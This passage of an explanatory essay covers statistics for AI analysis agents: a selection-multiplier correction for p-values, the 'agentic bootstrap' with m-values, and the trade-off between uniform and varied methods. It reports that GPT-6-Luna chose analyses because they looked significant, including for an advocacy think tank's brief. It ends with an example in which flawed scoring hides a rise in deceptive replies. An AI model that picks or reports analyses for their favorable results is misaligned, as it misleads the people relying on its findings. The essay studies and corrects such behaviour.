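4. The copy then judges whether its analysis matches the original one.

Suppose the copies choose the original analysis in a share a₁ of favorable subsamples and a share a₀ of the others. If p is the original p-value, the selection multiplier is:

λ = a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

The corrected p-value is λ × p. If the multiplier λ is 1, the agent is no more likely to choose the analysis when it looks good, so the p-value needs no correction.

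In one application, GPT-6-Luna studied a well-known survey of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, taken before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The agent reported that the increase had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. Copies of the agent chose the same analysis in 12.6% of favorable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. The multiplier of 1.72 increased the p-value to 0.043.

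In the simulations, the correction lowered GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 replays for each dataset. On data from three real studies with a made-up or randomly reassigned treatment, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%.

#### What the correction costs

The correction also makes the test miss some real effects. When the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment chosen in advance. Choosing the analysis beforehand is therefore better when the researcher already knows what to test.

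The method also works only if the agent repeats its choice fairly often. In 19 of the 99 usable datasets with no effect, no copy chose the original analysis again, so the multiplier couldn't be estimated. The correction assumes that the agent chooses an analysis in much the same way with smaller samples and describes its analysis accurately. It also assumes that the reported test would be valid if chosen in advance, so it can't fix an analysis that measures the wrong thing.

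### What a stable default protects against

Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved very differently on the restaurant survey. Its copies chose the original analysis in 90.2% of favorable subsamples and 90.4% of the others. This gives a multiplier of 1.00, so Sonnet's p-value of 0.041 needed no correction. The prompt had asked for the most statistically compelling finding, but Sonnet openly declined to lead with it in 97.1% of the replays.

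A strong analytic default can thus protect against selective reporting. If an agent would have used the same analysis whatever the result, the result cannot have influenced the choice. Gunsilius and colleagues also tested this with explicit rules. Under one rule, GPT-6-Luna had to report a particular regression of support for welfare on immigration, whatever the result. Under another, it had to report that regression if the estimate was negative and significant, and the most negative alternative otherwise. On the full data, both rules led to the same regression and the same p-value of 0.026. After correction, the p-value was still 0.026 under the first rule but 0.366 under the second.

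The same default leaves any shared bias in place. The restaurant comparison assumes that, without the higher minimum wage, employment in New Jersey would have changed as it did in Pennsylvania. If that assumption is wrong, nearly all of Sonnet's runs make the same error, and the multiplier is still 1. Their agreement also adds little information, because most of the runs repeat one analysis.

A model's default analysis can also reflect selective reporting in the published literature. If earlier researchers reported a specification because it gave a striking result, a model could learn it as the standard choice and use it every time. Replaying the agent wouldn't reveal this. Sonnet named the original paper on the restaurants in 18.7% of replays, so it may well have remembered the published analysis. When the researchers disguised the data, the copies chose the original analysis less often,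 about 77% of the time, but still equally often in favorable and other subsamples.

The protection can also vary within the same model. Sonnet reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials with no effects, so a default that holds on a famous dataset may not hold on an unfamiliar one.

### Varying the analysis instead of the data

An ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data and repeating the same analysis. The "agentic bootstrap" in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. In the immigration application, 60 agents, 20 for each of the study's three personas, each tried 100 specifications over ten rounds and could see their own earlier results. After the review of methods, 4,392 specifications remained. The whole set cost about $100.

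Readers can then compare a reported result with this distribution by computing the result's m-value, which is twice the share of specifications that gave a result at least as extreme in the same direction. For example, if a high result has an m-value of 0.04, 2% of the agents' specifications gave a result at least as high. An m-value measures how unusual a result is among analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect.

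The middle 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average specification's 95% confidence interval. The choice of specification therefore mattered more than sampling error. But some of that width comes from differences in the question, because the specifications used different welfare policies and measures of immigration. An analyst who cares only about housing policy faces less uncertainty than the full range suggests.

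#### What the distribution leaves out

The agentic bootstrap does not measure sampling uncertainty, because the data never change. It also can't detect an error that affects every specification, such as a misleading survey question, and it leaves out options that no agent tries. About 20% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that no agent had used. Balaji and colleagues warn that fixed lists of choices, like the seven dimensions in these prompts, can understate the uncertainty.

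The share of specifications that agree also depends on which ones the agents chose. In this set, 71% of the estimates were negative, but that does not mean there is a 71% chance that immigration reduces support for welfare. Specifications that measured the number of immigrants already in a country were much more likely to give negative estimates than those that measured new arrivals. If more agents had measured new arrivals, the share of negative estimates would probably have been lower, even without new evidence about immigration.

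Gunsilius and colleagues make the related criticism that adding a more extreme persona could make an unusual result look ordinary without any change in the data. They also found that agents with personas for and against immigration still reached opposing results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the original study. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its persona. If newer models all settle on similar analyses, an agentic bootstrap could give a narrower range even though the question is no less uncertain.

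A result can also have an ordinary m-value and still have been selected because it looked significant, so a careful reader would want both the m-value and the selection multiplier. When GPT-6-Luna prepared a brief for a think tank that favored immigration, it found a significant negative effect on support for the unemployed. The m-value was 0.23, which is fairly ordinary, but the multiplier was 2.42 because the agent was more likely to choose that analysis when it looked significant.

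### When is less variety better?

Some variety comes from mistakes, as when programs skipped files in the New Brunswick experiment or agents predicting futures prices tested their models on random days. Without these mistakes, the results would have been less varied and more accurate.

This argument gets weaker as agents improve. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 98.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses of the restaurant data, yet the agents used different measures of employment and different controls. When few analyses contain errors, more of the variety comes from debatable choices.

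Uniformity can be worth having even if the shared method is slightly biased, depending on how many runs the user can afford. Suppose a uniform method is always off by one point on average, and its runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of one point. A varied set of methods has no overall bias but a standard deviation of three points. The expected squared error of an average of n runs is 1 + 1/n for the uniform method and 9/n for the varied one:

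| Runs averaged | Uniform method | Varied methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.09 |

In this example, the uniform method is better for a single analysis, but the varied methods are better when someone averages more than eight. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of variety, because it assumes that the methods' errors are independent and cancel out. Kohli's results with nine models suggest that errors often don't cancel out. Averaging also makes little sense when methods answer different questions, such as how much dollar volume grew and how much share volume grew.

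Uniform methods also make results easier to compare. If studies of different school programs all measure reading with the same test, differences in their results are less likely to come from the tests. This only helps if the method is fixed before anyone sees the results and its bias affects everything being compared in the same way.

The second condition can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the hypothetical developer tests its next model with the same flawed scoring method, and the true rate of deceptive replies has risen from 10% to 12%. If omissions still make up 60% of those replies, the measured rate rises from 4% to 4.8%, and the developer correctly concludes that the new model is worse. But if omissions now make up 75%, the measured rate falls to 3% and the new model looks safer.
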